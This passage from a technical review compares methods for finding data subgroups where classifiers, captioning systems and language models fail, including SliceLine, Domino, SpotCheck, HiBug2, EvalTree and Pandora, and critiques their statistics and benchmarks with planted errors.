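At a weight of 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as balancing the two parts, no slice can score above 0. A slice can't contain more than all of the errors, so one with a twentieth of the rows, for example, can have at most 20 times the average error. The penalty therefore always equals or exceeds the reward. A usable weight has to be higher, and most of their experiments use 0.95.

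The guarantee comes from upper bounds on the scores. Adding a condition to a description can remove rows and errors but never add them. The error rate can rise, but the number of errors and the minimum slice size limit how far. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 applicants are self-employed and the model makes 60 errors on them. SliceLine's default minimum size is 1% of the rows (and never under 32), which is 100 here. The worst possible subgroup would have all 60 errors in 100 rows, and would score 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 99 = −0.20. Since even this score is negative, the search can discard every description that includes "self-employed" without checking their rows. Once its list of slices is full, it also discards any group whose upper bound doesn't beat the lowest score on the list.

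On the Adult dataset, a census table with 32,561 rows and 14 columns, SliceLine completed its search even with no limit on the number of conditions in a slice description. It took 5.6 seconds with a limit of three conditions, and at most 68 seconds in any setting. Slice Finder took over 100 seconds on the same data, but it solved a different problem and ran on a different machine.

Pruning removes little in a census table of 2.5 million rows, because some columns are so closely related that even long descriptions cover many people. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to limit descriptions to three or four conditions for this and two other datasets, so the guarantee covers only slices within that limit.

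Their largest test used one day of advertising clicks from the company Criteo, with 192 million rows, on a cluster of 13 machines.

| Conditions | Candidates | Slices large enough | Time elapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75,573,541 | 209 | 16 minutes |
| 2 | 1,209 | 668 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 1,644 | 1,622 | 22 minutes |
| 4 | 4,305 | 4,305 | 25 minutes |
| 5 | 8,801 | 8,801 | 32 minutes |
| 6 | 13,248 | 13,248 | 42 minutes |

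Most of the saving comes from the first row. Only 209 of 75.6 million column values are common enough to meet the minimum size, and the search ignores the rest.

### Small groups that matter

The model makes 40 errors on the 50-row slice in the example, where about five would be expected, and Slice Finder's test gives a *t* of 12.4, too large to attribute to chance. SliceLine still can't report the slice at a weight of 0.95, because even if the model got all 50 rows wrong, the score would be negative (0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 199 = −1.40). Raising the weight to 0.99 ranks the small slice above the large one, but the user must also lower the minimum size, because the default excludes any slice under 100 rows. In the census table of 2.5 million rows, the default excludes any group of fewer than about 24,600 people.

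If a slice's 50 rows are patients with a rare disease, it should not be scored by its effect on overall accuracy. A team that already knows which small groups matter should measure the model's performance on each one directly. Testing one group chosen in advance doesn't require correcting for thousands of other tests, so 50 rows can be enough.

The size penalty does help prevent false discoveries. Sagadeeva and Boehm run no significance test, and argue that the minimum size and a person's inspection of the results make false discoveries unlikely. This is convincing for the table of 10,000 rows, where a slice of 100 rows needs an error rate above 62% to score above 0. A slice with a true error rate of 10% will not reach that by chance. The argument is less convincing for a table of 1,000 rows, where a slice of 32 rows needs only nine errors. About one in 300 harmless slices of that size would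 have that many by chance, so a search through 3,000 of them would flag about ten.

### Testing slices on fresh data

Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C. (2022) also criticise SliceLine for giving no measure of uncertainty. Their system from Google, *AutoSlicer*, resamples the data 20 times to estimate how much each slice's result could vary. It then explores slices, starting with those that came closest to significance. On a census dataset, this search found 374 significant slices in about an eighth of the computing time of a full search, which found 303. The counts differ partly because the resampling is random.

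It is hard to tell how many of these slices reflect real failures. Liu and colleagues treat every slice with a p-value below 0.01 as significant, and the full search tested 63,861 slices. If none of them had a real failure, about 640 would still have fallen below that threshold by chance. The count of 303 leaves out slices contained in other significant ones, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a 1% threshold is clearly too loose for a search of this size.

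A stricter check is to search one part of the data for failing slices and test those slices on a held-out part. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that rank cases, such as patients by risk. It measures performance with ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For each slice found, it draws 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance from the held-out part and counts how often the model performs at least as badly on a random group as on the slice. It then corrects for the number of slices tested.

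When the search targeted only the worst AUC, its top slices averaged 22 to 29 rows, close to the permitted minimum of 20. Only one of the 25 top slices across five datasets passed the test. When the search also favoured larger slices with balanced classes, 77 of the first 100 passed on the Adult data, but none of 41 passed on a dataset of only 690 rows.

Siegl and colleagues also planted a failure in 54 rows of the Adult data by reversing the model's ranking there. The full search listed the planted slice first, while the basic search missed it. With two other performance measures, the full search missed it too. This is only one planted slice, but it shows that a search's success can depend on the performance measure used.

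The choice of statistic for comparing slices should depend on which errors do harm. A bank may care less about average error than about how often its model rejects good customers. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) compares any chosen statistic, such as the false-positive rate, between a group and the whole dataset.

### Missing columns and unknown causes

All these methods depend on which columns the data contains. If a bank's model fails on applications from one faulty web form, and no column records the form, the search may return an age group that often used it, or nothing. Numeric columns cause a milder version of this problem because the search must first divide them into ranges. A failure among people under 25 is harder to detect if the range runs from 20 to 30.

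Finding a failing slice in a table also doesn't explain why the model fails on it. In Slice Finder's census test, a random forest did badly on married people. It may have learned something wrong about marriage, or incomes above and below $50,000 may be more evenly mixed among married people, which would make their incomes harder for any model to predict. Collecting more data on married people might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

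In *Context-Aware Testing*, Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection, that a search using only the data values wastes tests on combinations nobody would care about, such as eye colour and height in a cancer model. Their system gives a language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) the column names and a summary of the data, and asks it where the classifier is likely to fail and why. The system then checks each suggestion against the data. In one medical example, the data supported a suggested weakness on patients aged 72 and over, for whom accuracy differed from the average by 19 percentage points. The data did not support another suggested weakness, on patients with several illnesses.

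On a prostate cancer dataset with a logistic regression classifier, the top slice from this system had an accuracy gap of 37 percentage points on unseen data. SliceLine's top slice had a gap of 26 points and Slice Finder's had a gap of 1 point, though Slice Finder puts large slices first and isn't designed to maximise the gap. In a simulation with planted failures in three of five subgroups, the system missed 38% of them and SliceLine missed 70%.

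The simulation suits the new system because its columns, gender, race, age, income and education, are among the first anyone would suggest. The faulty web form would be a harder test. Rauba and colleagues also acknowledge that the system needs meaningful column names, but the credit card data in Slice Finder's experiments had columns named "V14" and "V10".

### Tools in use

SliceLine is built into SystemDS, a machine-learning system from Apache. In 2022 the bot-detection company DataDome released a Python version as free software, which is documented in *Sliceline* (de Daran, 2025). Siegl and colleagues added their method to pysubgroup, another free Python package.

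*Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) finds no clear consensus on which method suits which problem, and suggests that data scientists may not usually search for slices when they explore a dataset, even though tools are available. The paper reports interviews with three specialists in subgroup analysis, who worked in health technology, algorithmic fairness and biomedical informatics. All three relied mainly on prior knowledge and improvised charts. One had thousands of diagnosis codes to consider and used published research to decide which to examine. The paper's tool, also called Divisi, is meant to make automatic search fit this way of working. It gives up exactness for speed, so that an analyst can change the ranking, edit a slice's conditions and search again within a session.

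## Finding failing slices in images and text, tested on planted errors

Searches like SliceLine need data in columns, which photographs don't have. A colour photo at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, is a list of about 150,000 brightness values. A condition on one of them, such as "the top left pixel is dark", doesn't describe a group that anyone would recognise. Conditions on words are a little more useful, but people can ask the same question in many different ways. A method for images or text therefore has to create its own groups before it can compare their error rates.

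Some methods cluster the inputs by their embeddings and then describe the clusters. Others describe every input with a fixed list of attributes and then search combinations of those attributes. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) calls these approaches "slice-then-tag" and "tag-then-slice".

### Clustering embeddings

An image classifier processes a picture in layers, and the numbers in the layer just before its output can serve as an embedding. GEORGE, a method Sohoni and colleagues published in 2020, compresses these embeddings to at most two dimensions and then clusters the pictures of each class separately. If the classifier makes far more errors on one cluster of dog pictures than on the other dog pictures, that cluster is a candidate slice.

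Spotlight, from d'Eon and colleagues (2022), searches for high loss directly. It places a round region with soft edges in the embedding space, then moves and resizes it in many small steps to raise the average loss inside. A minimum size, usually 2% of the validation data, stops the region from shrinking to the single worst picture. However, loss doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. If a classifier gives a car a 10% chance of being a car and gives a boat a 90% chance of being a car, both predictions have a loss of 2.3, so one region can mix cars the classifier misses with boats it mistakes for cars.

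*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by treating the true label and the prediction as separate facts about each case. Its method, also called Domino, has three steps.

The first step embeds the images with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Images and phrases therefore share one embedding space, which the last step relies on.

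The second step fits a mixture model, a statistical model which assumes that every case comes from one of several hidden groups. Each group *j* has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a frequency for each true label and a frequency for each prediction. If *z* is a case's embedding, *y* its label and *ŷ* the classifier's prediction, the case fits the model to this degree:

fit = sum over groups *j* of P(*j*) × P(*z*|*j*) × P(*y*|*j*)^γ × P(*ŷ*|*j*)^γ

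An algorithm alternates between estimating which group each case belongs to and updating the groups' properties, to increase the total log fit over all cases. The exponent γ sets how heavily the label and prediction are weighted relative to the embedding. Suppose 90% of the pictures in groups A and B show cars, and the classifier answers "car" for 90% of group A but only 20% of group B. For a car that the classifier missed, the label and prediction terms are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in group A and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in group B. These terms make group B's fit eight times better at γ = 1 and about a billion times better at γ = 10, the value used in the experiments.

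A weight that large is useful because an embedding has over a hundred dimensions, and small differences in each of them multiply. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding the loss to the embedding as one more number often failed, probably because the other dimensions outweighed it. Raising γ gives groups with more errors but less similar examples. Domino fits 25 groups and returns those where the label and prediction frequencies differ most. In the example, it would return group B but not group A.

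The third step describes the slice in words. Domino takes the average embedding of the slice and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. For a slice of cars, this removes what all cars have in common. Domino then returns the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For chest X-rays, they were passages from doctors' reports.

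*An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues) applies Domino to a standard ImageNet classifier used as a car detector. The classifier made 155 errors on 50,000 validation photos. Scrolling through the errors showed no obvious pattern, although some cars had the wrong label. One of Domino's slices contained 15 photos, mostly missed cars, and its descriptions suggested that the photos were taken from inside a car. Other slices contained vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, while a sixth slice had no recognisable theme. The example is encouraging, but nobody knows how many failing slices Domino missed.

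### Planting failures and counting hits

To measure that, Eyuboglu and colleagues altered training data so that classifiers trained on it would fail on a known group. They planted three kinds of slice, based on a survey of failures that other researchers had reported.

| Planted slice | How the experimenters cause the failure | Test settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare group | Keep so few examples of a subclass that it makes up 1–10% of its class | 202 |
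| Misleading correlation | Select images so that the label correlates with another attribute, at a strength of 0.2–0.8 | 706 |
| Noisy labels | Give 1–30% of a subclass the wrong label | 327 |

Each setting consists of a dataset, a classifier and a planted slice on which the classifier's accuracy is more than 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere. Of the 1,235 settings, 984 use everyday photos or portraits, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity.

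In one example, the task is to detect neckties in celebrity portraits. The experimenters select the portraits so that people with ties usually wear glasses and people without ties usually don't. The trained classifier is correct for 99% of all people without ties, but for only about half of those who wear glasses. The planted slice is people who wear glasses but no tie.

The usual score is precision-at-10. The experimenters take the ten images that belong most strongly to a returned slice and calculate the fraction that are in the planted slice. If seven of the ten show people wearing glasses and no tie, precision-at-10 is 0.7. Domino scored 1.0 on this planted slice.

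When a method returns several slices, the score uses only the one that best matches the planted slice, so even random groups can score above zero. If a planted slice holds 5% of the images, ten random images will include 0.5 members on average, but the best of ten such groups will include about 1.7 and score 0.17. The measure also ignores coverage, so a method that finds only ten of 500 failing images gets a perfect score if it ranks those ten first.

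Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the 1,235 settings, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The slices it missed included many where the failure had a clear name. On everyday photos and portraits, Domino ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first among thousands of candidate phrases in 35% of settings with rare groups, 41% with correlations and 39% with noisy labels.

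The gain from combining images and text depended on whether the predictions were simulated or came from trained classifiers. Eyuboglu and colleagues also ran Domino on simulated predictions, drawn at random with a higher error rate inside the planted slice. On these, CLIP embeddings scored 9 points higher for everyday photos than embeddings from BiT, a network trained on images alone. With trained classifiers, these two general-purpose embeddings did equally well, and both scored nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own embeddings. Text therefore seems to have mattered there only for describing the slices. The advantage over the classifier's own embeddings was much smaller when the planted error was a correlation, because a classifier that relies on glasses to detect ties has to represent glasses.

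When every method used the same embeddings, Domino's mixture model scored 0.64 on rare groups and noisy labels in everyday photos, about twice the score of GEORGE, the next best method. On correlations, though, just sorting the images into correct answers, false positives and false negatives worked better than Domino. This makes sense in the necktie example, where most false positives are people with glasses, so no clustering is needed.

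### Knowing every failure in advance

A classifier with a planted failure may also fail on other groups, such as the striped tabbies in Bansal and Weld's study, and precision-at-10 counts those as misses.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built a test called SpotCheck to remove this uncertainty. They call failing slices blindspots. SpotCheck draws simple pictures of shapes that vary in features such as size, colour and texture, and trains a classifier to say whether a picture contains a square. Inside each blindspot, such as pictures with both a square and a circle, every training label is wrong. The classifiers had about 99% accuracy outside the blindspots and close to 0% inside, so there were no other sizeable failures.

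Because Plumb and colleagues know every blindspot, they can count false alarms as well as hits. A group returned by a method belongs to a blindspot if enough of the group's pictures come from that blindspot. A blindspot counts as found if the groups that belong to it together cover enough of its pictures. If a classifier has three blindspots and a method finds two, the discovery rate is 67%. If the method returns five groups and one belongs to no blindspot, the false discovery rate is 20%.

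They also object to judging a method by the error rate of the groups it returns. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people. If a method returns only the other 10% as a group, that group has 0% accuracy, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

Plumb and colleagues' own method, PlaneSpot, compresses the classifier's embeddings to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third and clusters the result. It ranks each cluster by its error rate multiplied by its number of errors. In 100 configurations with one to three blindspots each, PlaneSpot was competitive with Spotlight, Domino and another method, and in many cases better. Plumb and colleagues found similar trends on 100,000 real photos. A later paper, *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), used SpotCheck to compare its clustering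 method with PlaneSpot.

### Describing the images first

Chen and colleagues argue that clusters in an embedding are often hard to interpret because they mix several properties. They cite a user study by Johnson and colleagues (2023) and descriptions such as "a photo of setup by banana". HiBug2 instead turns the images into a table and searches its columns.

It starts by asking a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, for attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image. Some questions show the model pairs of images and ask how they differ. Others ask what might make the task hard, such as features that make two similar classes easy to confuse. For a car detector, the list might include viewpoint, lighting and whether something blocks the car. The model then proposes values for each attribute, such as "interior", "front" and "side" for viewpoint,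 and adds more after viewing a sample of the data. Finally, it assigns every image one value per attribute.

The search works much like SliceLine's, with a minimum group size of ten images. If only eight photos show a car interior at night, the search skips "interior, night, blocked view". It also drops a group if the classifier does better on it than on the larger group it came from, because the added condition doesn't help locate the errors. Chen and colleagues report that the search is 510 times faster than checking every combination.

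They also report about 500 distinct failing slices for CLIP as a classifier. As with Slice Finder's results on the census data, several of these may describe the same problem, and groups as small as ten images can look bad by chance.

If nobody asks about an attribute, such as dirt on the camera lens, the search has no data on it and can't find failures that depend on it. A clustering method could still group the photos taken through a dirty lens, and a person might recognise what they have in common.

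### Measuring coherence without labels

Precision-at-10 needs a planted slice, so an operator with a real classifier can't compute it. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure of coherence that needs only the embeddings. They link each image to its *k* nearest neighbours and count the links that stay inside a slice:

manifold compactness = links between members of the slice / number of members

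Suppose *k* is 10 and a slice contains 100 of 10,000 images. If an average of six of each member's ten nearest neighbours are also in the slice, its compactness is 6. A random set of 100 images would have a compactness of about 0.1.

The measure is based on chains of neighbours rather than distance to a central point, so a long, curved cluster can still count as coherent. Yu and colleagues tested it on celebrity portraits by moving from broad groups, such as men, to narrower ones, such as blond men. Compactness rose at every step, as it should if narrower groups are more alike. Variance, an ordinary measure of spread, should have fallen each time but sometimes didn't.

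Their search method, MCSD, gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise the total loss in the slice plus λ times the number of links inside it. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small, and λ sets how much coherence counts. An isolated image with a high loss adds no links, so the search tends to select errors that are close to other errors. MCSD uses only the loss and the embedding, so it can be used for other tasks, and Yu and colleagues also apply it to object detection and to a model that flags toxic comments.

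They compared four methods on dcbench, a collection of planted slices from the Domino project. The table shows precision-at-10.

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare group | Noisy labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlaneSpot | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Spotlight | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Domino | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| MCSD | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

PlaneSpot came last here, although it did well in the tests by Plumb and colleagues, possibly because it uses the classifier's own embeddings. SpotCheck's classifiers learned to give the wrong answer throughout each blindspot, so they had to represent it internally. A classifier trained on few examples of a rare group may not represent that group at all. In both comparisons, the researchers who ran the test had designed one of the leading methods.

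### Errors on single objects

An object detector is meant to locate and name every object in a picture, but it can find five bicycles in a street scene and miss the sixth. A method that treats the whole picture as one case can't show which bicycle caused the error. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Apple that tests written hypotheses about individual objects.

A language model first proposes hypotheses about why the task might be hard, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model captions regions of actual images, and recurring details in the captions become further hypotheses. The vision-language model then answers whether each hypothesis applies to each region, and the relative strength of "yes" and "no" gives a score between 0 and 1. A hypothesis counts as a failing slice if the error rate rises with that score. To check this, the method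 sorts the regions with scores above 0.5, fits a line to the errors in each of many overlapping windows, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

Taking the steepest of many lines makes a chance pattern more likely to pass. However, a rank-correlation test that also requires statistical significance gave almost the same combined precision and recall score (F1), 0.78 compared with 0.77. Its result changed little after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

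Zhang and colleagues used naturally occurring errors, not planted ones, for their main test. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 public images. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors and defined 42 slices, such as dumpsters that look like trucks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices.

On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73 and HiBug2 had 0.63. Over the first five regions they were almost equal, with GH-ESD at 0.78 and HiBug2 at up to 0.77. Of the 102 slices GH-ESD returned, 74% were related to a slice the experts had defined, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. These percentages are weaker evidence, because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which slices were related and had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses.

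Hypotheses also suit the task better than attributes. "Bicycle partially occluded by a person" describes a relation between two objects, while a list of tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" doesn't specify which object is in front. Most of the useful hypotheses came from general knowledge. Hypotheses from the task description alone scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those from the image captions alone and 0.73 for the two together.

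### Slices made of concepts

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, so they describe what the images in a slice look like, which may be unrelated to why the classifier got them wrong. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to connect the descriptions to the causes of the errors by using concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts human-readable concepts, such as a bird's size or wing colour, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone.

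For the misclassified validation images, CB-SLICE switches each concept on or off and measures how much the predicted class changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect and clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts. To explain a cluster, it changes the concepts again and reports the ones that most affect which cluster an image belongs to.

One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear on water and land birds on land. A classifier can learn to judge by the background, so the two failing slices are water birds on land and land birds on water. In one cluster of misclassified land birds, CB-SLICE reported that the model had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size". About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The model classified roughly 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't explain its errors.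 A developer who knew only the bird type and background would have missed the confusion about size.

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with older methods on four datasets. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and the task in MNIST-Sum is to add two handwritten digits. The table shows precision-at-10 for concept bottleneck models that learned the concepts before the classes.

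| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Konforti and colleagues suggest that CB-SLICE does well because it clusters only the errors. If so, some of the older methods might improve if they did the same. CB-SLICE also benefits from its concepts, which included the background in Waterbirds and, in MNIST-Sum, the red colouring that the experimenters had used to mislead the model. It could therefore use the attribute that defined the failing slice, but an operator searching for an unknown failure might not have thought to label that attribute. Operators who don't already use a concept bottleneck model also have to train one, and its errors may differ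 from those of the deployed model.

Scores from different papers aren't comparable, even for the same method on the same dataset. Domino scored between 0.53 and 0.72 on Waterbirds in the tests by Konforti and colleagues, depending on the classifier, but Zhang and colleagues list it at 1.00. The validation data may explain part of the gap. The training data has a misleading link between bird and background. The official validation set doesn't have this link, but Konforti and colleagues replaced that set with a sample of the training data. Birds on the "wrong" background are therefore rarer in their version, which makes it harder to collect ten correct images.

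Waterbirds is also too easy a test to tell the best methods apart. Zhang and colleagues list four methods with a perfect score, including Domino and their own. On NICO++, a dataset with more kinds of objects and backgrounds, Domino scored 0.24 to 0.27, while GH-ESD scored 0.64 to 0.69.

### Weak areas of language models

A benchmark usually combines a language model's results on many subjects into one score. To find weak areas, researchers group the questions by the skill or topic they test. Moayeri, Nushi and colleagues (2024) create "skill-slices" by using a language model to sort the questions into a single level of skill categories. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, object that a fixed level can be too broad to locate a problem or too narrow to give a useful summary.

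EvalTree instead organises questions into a tree of skills. A language model writes a short description of the skill each question needs, without mentioning the question's content. Another model embeds the descriptions, and a clustering algorithm repeatedly divides them into smaller groups until every branch ends in a single question. A language model then names each group by summarising the groups below it, so "algebra" might contain "four operations" and "abstract algebra".

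EvalTree searches for weak areas from the top of the tree down. For each group, it uses a binomial test to check whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold chosen by the user. Suppose the threshold is 60%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would answer 49 or fewer of 100 questions correctly only about 2% of the time. It would answer 10 or fewer of 20 correctly 24% of the time, so a group of 20 questions with 10 correct answers doesn't count as weak. EvalTree reports a group only if all of its sufficiently large subgroups also fail the threshold. If a model is good at the four operations but bad at abstract algebra, the search goes further down instead of reporting "algebra".

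MATH is a benchmark of competition problems. On it, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had 75.1% accuracy on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry with trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of groups tested, but advise users to account for it when they set the threshold. Unlike the α-investing in Slice Finder, this doesn't limit the share of false alarms to a known level.

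The EvalTree paper planted weaknesses without training a model. It chose a list of weak skills and generated artificial results with lower success on the questions that need those skills. It then measured how far the questions behind the reported weaknesses overlapped with those behind the planted ones. On MATH and on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, EvalTree recovered the planted weaknesses more precisely and completely than two earlier methods. A language model decided which questions belonged to each skill, so the score also depends on its judgement. The planted weaknesses were also skills that someone could write down, which suits a method that groups questions by written descriptions of skills.

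### Failures that nobody planted

The planted slices for images have a similar bias. In portraits they come from a list of 40 attributes, and in ImageNet from the class names. A natural failure may not have a name, such as when a classifier fails on photos with an unusual mix of haze, angle and colour. Domino can describe that group only with phrases from its list, and HiBug2 can find it only through its attributes. Yu and colleagues raise this objection to dcbench, though they still use it for their main comparison.

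Natural failures can also overlap. A car detector might fail on photos taken at night and on photos taken from inside the car, and some photos will be both. Domino's mixture model assumes each photo comes from one group, so it may split the shared photos between two slices or put them in a third. SpotCheck includes up to three blindspots per classifier, while a deployed model could have dozens, some of them much weaker. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that slices were especially hard to recover when the planted cause was weak, such as a slight correlation.

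Using real errors doesn't remove this difficulty if researchers correct some of them first. Zhang and colleagues used errors from working detectors, but they replaced the model's prediction with the right answer for every object outside their 42 slices. This made the scores easier to interpret, since every remaining error belonged to a known slice, but it also removed the scattered, unexplained errors that a developer would normally have to search through.

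A failing slice may not form a cluster in the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues' survey of reported failures includes a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays. Its results depended partly on the scanner, the hospital department and the time at which the scan was ordered. When researchers balanced the test data to remove these and similar links, the model did little better than chance. CLIP was trained mostly on everyday images and may not capture such differences, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate embeddings for medical data on pairs of scans and doctors' reports. Those embeddings help only if the reports mention the relevant property, and a report on a hip is unlikely to mention the scanner. If the embedding scatters the affected X-rays among all the others, a clustering method will return other groups, and the developer will have no sign that it missed this one.

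## Tracing failures through the parts of a working system

Most tests with planted errors use a single classifier. Many products chain several models together, and when the output is wrong, nobody knows in advance which model is at fault. Two studies examined this problem in a working system that writes a one-sentence description of a photo. The system was among the winners of a 2015 captioning contest and became the basis for software that describes images to visually impaired people. It has three parts:

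- The visual detector lists words that fit the image, from a vocabulary of 1,000, and gives each a confidence score.
- The language model turns those words into 500 likely captions, without access to the image.
- The reranker compares the captions with the image and picks the best one.

### Correcting one part at a time

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a caption that mentions a blender when the picture contains none. The detector listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model used the word in an odd sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence. Any of the three could have prevented the error, so the caption alone doesn't show which one to repair.

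Nushi and colleagues simulated repairs to the captioning system by paying workers to correct the output of one part, then running the rest of the system on the corrected version. For the detector, workers removed wrong words from its list and added missing ones. For the language model, they marked captions that weren't fluent or made no sense, and the system discarded those. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. In a test on 1,000 images, five workers rated each final caption from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of them gave it a 4 or 5.

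| Corrected part | Satisfactory captions | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | +11.3 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | −0.7 |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | +1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three parts | 86.9% | +29.1 |

Improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, the reverse of what the system's designers had assumed. Correcting the language model cost $900 of the test's $1,850 total and produced the smallest gain. Most captions with bad language had other faults too, so better language rarely made them satisfactory.

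Correcting the activities didn't help. The drop of 0.7 points is only seven images, which could easily be variation between raters, but individual cases show how a correct repair can do harm. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse because the language model rated a bear with glasses as unlikely and produced a sentence about a person instead. A team that measured only the detector's accuracy would have reported progress on this image. Some fixes also slightly lowered the ratings of captions that had been satisfactory, a problem related to the negative flips that occur when developers update a model.

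These gains are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because no team can build a detector that matches the majority vote of several people. The reranker test also had an advantage over the other two, because people rated the captions that people had chosen, with no later part in between to introduce errors. Even so, better choices couldn't fix every image, since most workers found no good caption among the top ten for 19.2% of them. The study shows which part limits the system most, but not which is easiest to improve. For the reranker, Nushi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the similarity between caption and image, because the reranker often chose captions containing words that the detector had scored low.

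### Pandora

The simulated repairs compare the parts over all images together. *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) uses the same images, ratings and corrections to find when the system fails and what its parts are doing when it does. Its method, Pandora, tries to predict whether people will find a caption satisfactory. It can use four kinds of information, called views.

| | From crowd workers | From the system |
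| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Objects and activities that workers say belong in the caption | Objects and activities that the detector listed |
| Components | Quality of each part's output, such as the share of the detector's words that are right | Confidence of each part in its output |

Views based on crowd workers' labels describe what is actually in the image, but each label costs money. The other views use information the system produces for every image it processes, so an operator could use them to flag a doubtful caption before a user receives it.

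Pandora first groups images by their lists of objects, while Domino groups them by embeddings. Pandora uses hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. If the clusters are too detailed, a user can merge neighbouring ones, such as snowboarding and skiing. The 1,000 images formed 30 clusters.

Pandora then trains a separate decision tree for each cluster. Each path through a tree is a readable rule, for example that captions in the cluster usually fail when the detector lists a certain word. A tree often leaves out a feature that overlaps with one it already uses, so Pandora also ranks all features by mutual information. This measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

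The share of satisfactory captions was 57.8% overall but varied widely between clusters, from 80% for baseball to 45.5% for a cluster labelled "man", whose most frequent words included "phone", "tie" and "hat". When Pandora formed the clusters from the detector's words instead of the workers' words, the figure for baseball fell to 62.8%. This suggests that the detector often reports baseball in pictures unrelated to it. The decision tree for this cluster showed that the caption was usually wrong if the detector also listed "kite".

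Another warning sign was the word "cat". The detector listed it for 20% of the images although only 3.8% contained a cat, so at least four out of five of its cat detections were false. In the ranking for the whole dataset, "cat" was the second most informative feature from the detector's output.

### Comparing the trees with a simple guess

With the content view from crowd workers, the separate trees predicted the outcome correctly for 75.6% of images, compared with 59.7% for a single tree trained on all of them. Always predicting "satisfactory" would be right for 57.8% of the images, so the single tree was only 1.9 percentage points better than that guess.

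The separate trees should be compared with a stricter baseline, because someone who knows the cluster can guess its more common outcome. Nushi and colleagues don't report this baseline, but it can be calculated from the satisfaction rates they give for ten of the 30 clusters.

| Cluster | Satisfactory | Guessing the more common outcome | Content tree | Component tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
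| Baseball | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Kitchen | 58.6% | 58.6% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Waterfront | 60.4% | 60.4% | 67.0% | 75.0% |
| Snowboard | 75.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Man | 45.5% | 54.5% | 67.5% | 84.2% |
| Tennis | 65.6% | 65.6% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Trains | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 83.3% |
| City scene | 66.7% | 66.7% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Vegetables | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Desk | 72.4% | 72.4% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

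The content tree gains 18 points over the guess for kitchens and nothing for trains. Across the ten clusters, weighted equally, guessing averages 71% and the content trees average 81%. The trees add information, but a good part of their lead over the single tree comes from knowing the cluster. The ten clusters in the table may also be favourable examples, since the content trees' 81% average on them is above the 75.6% for all 30.

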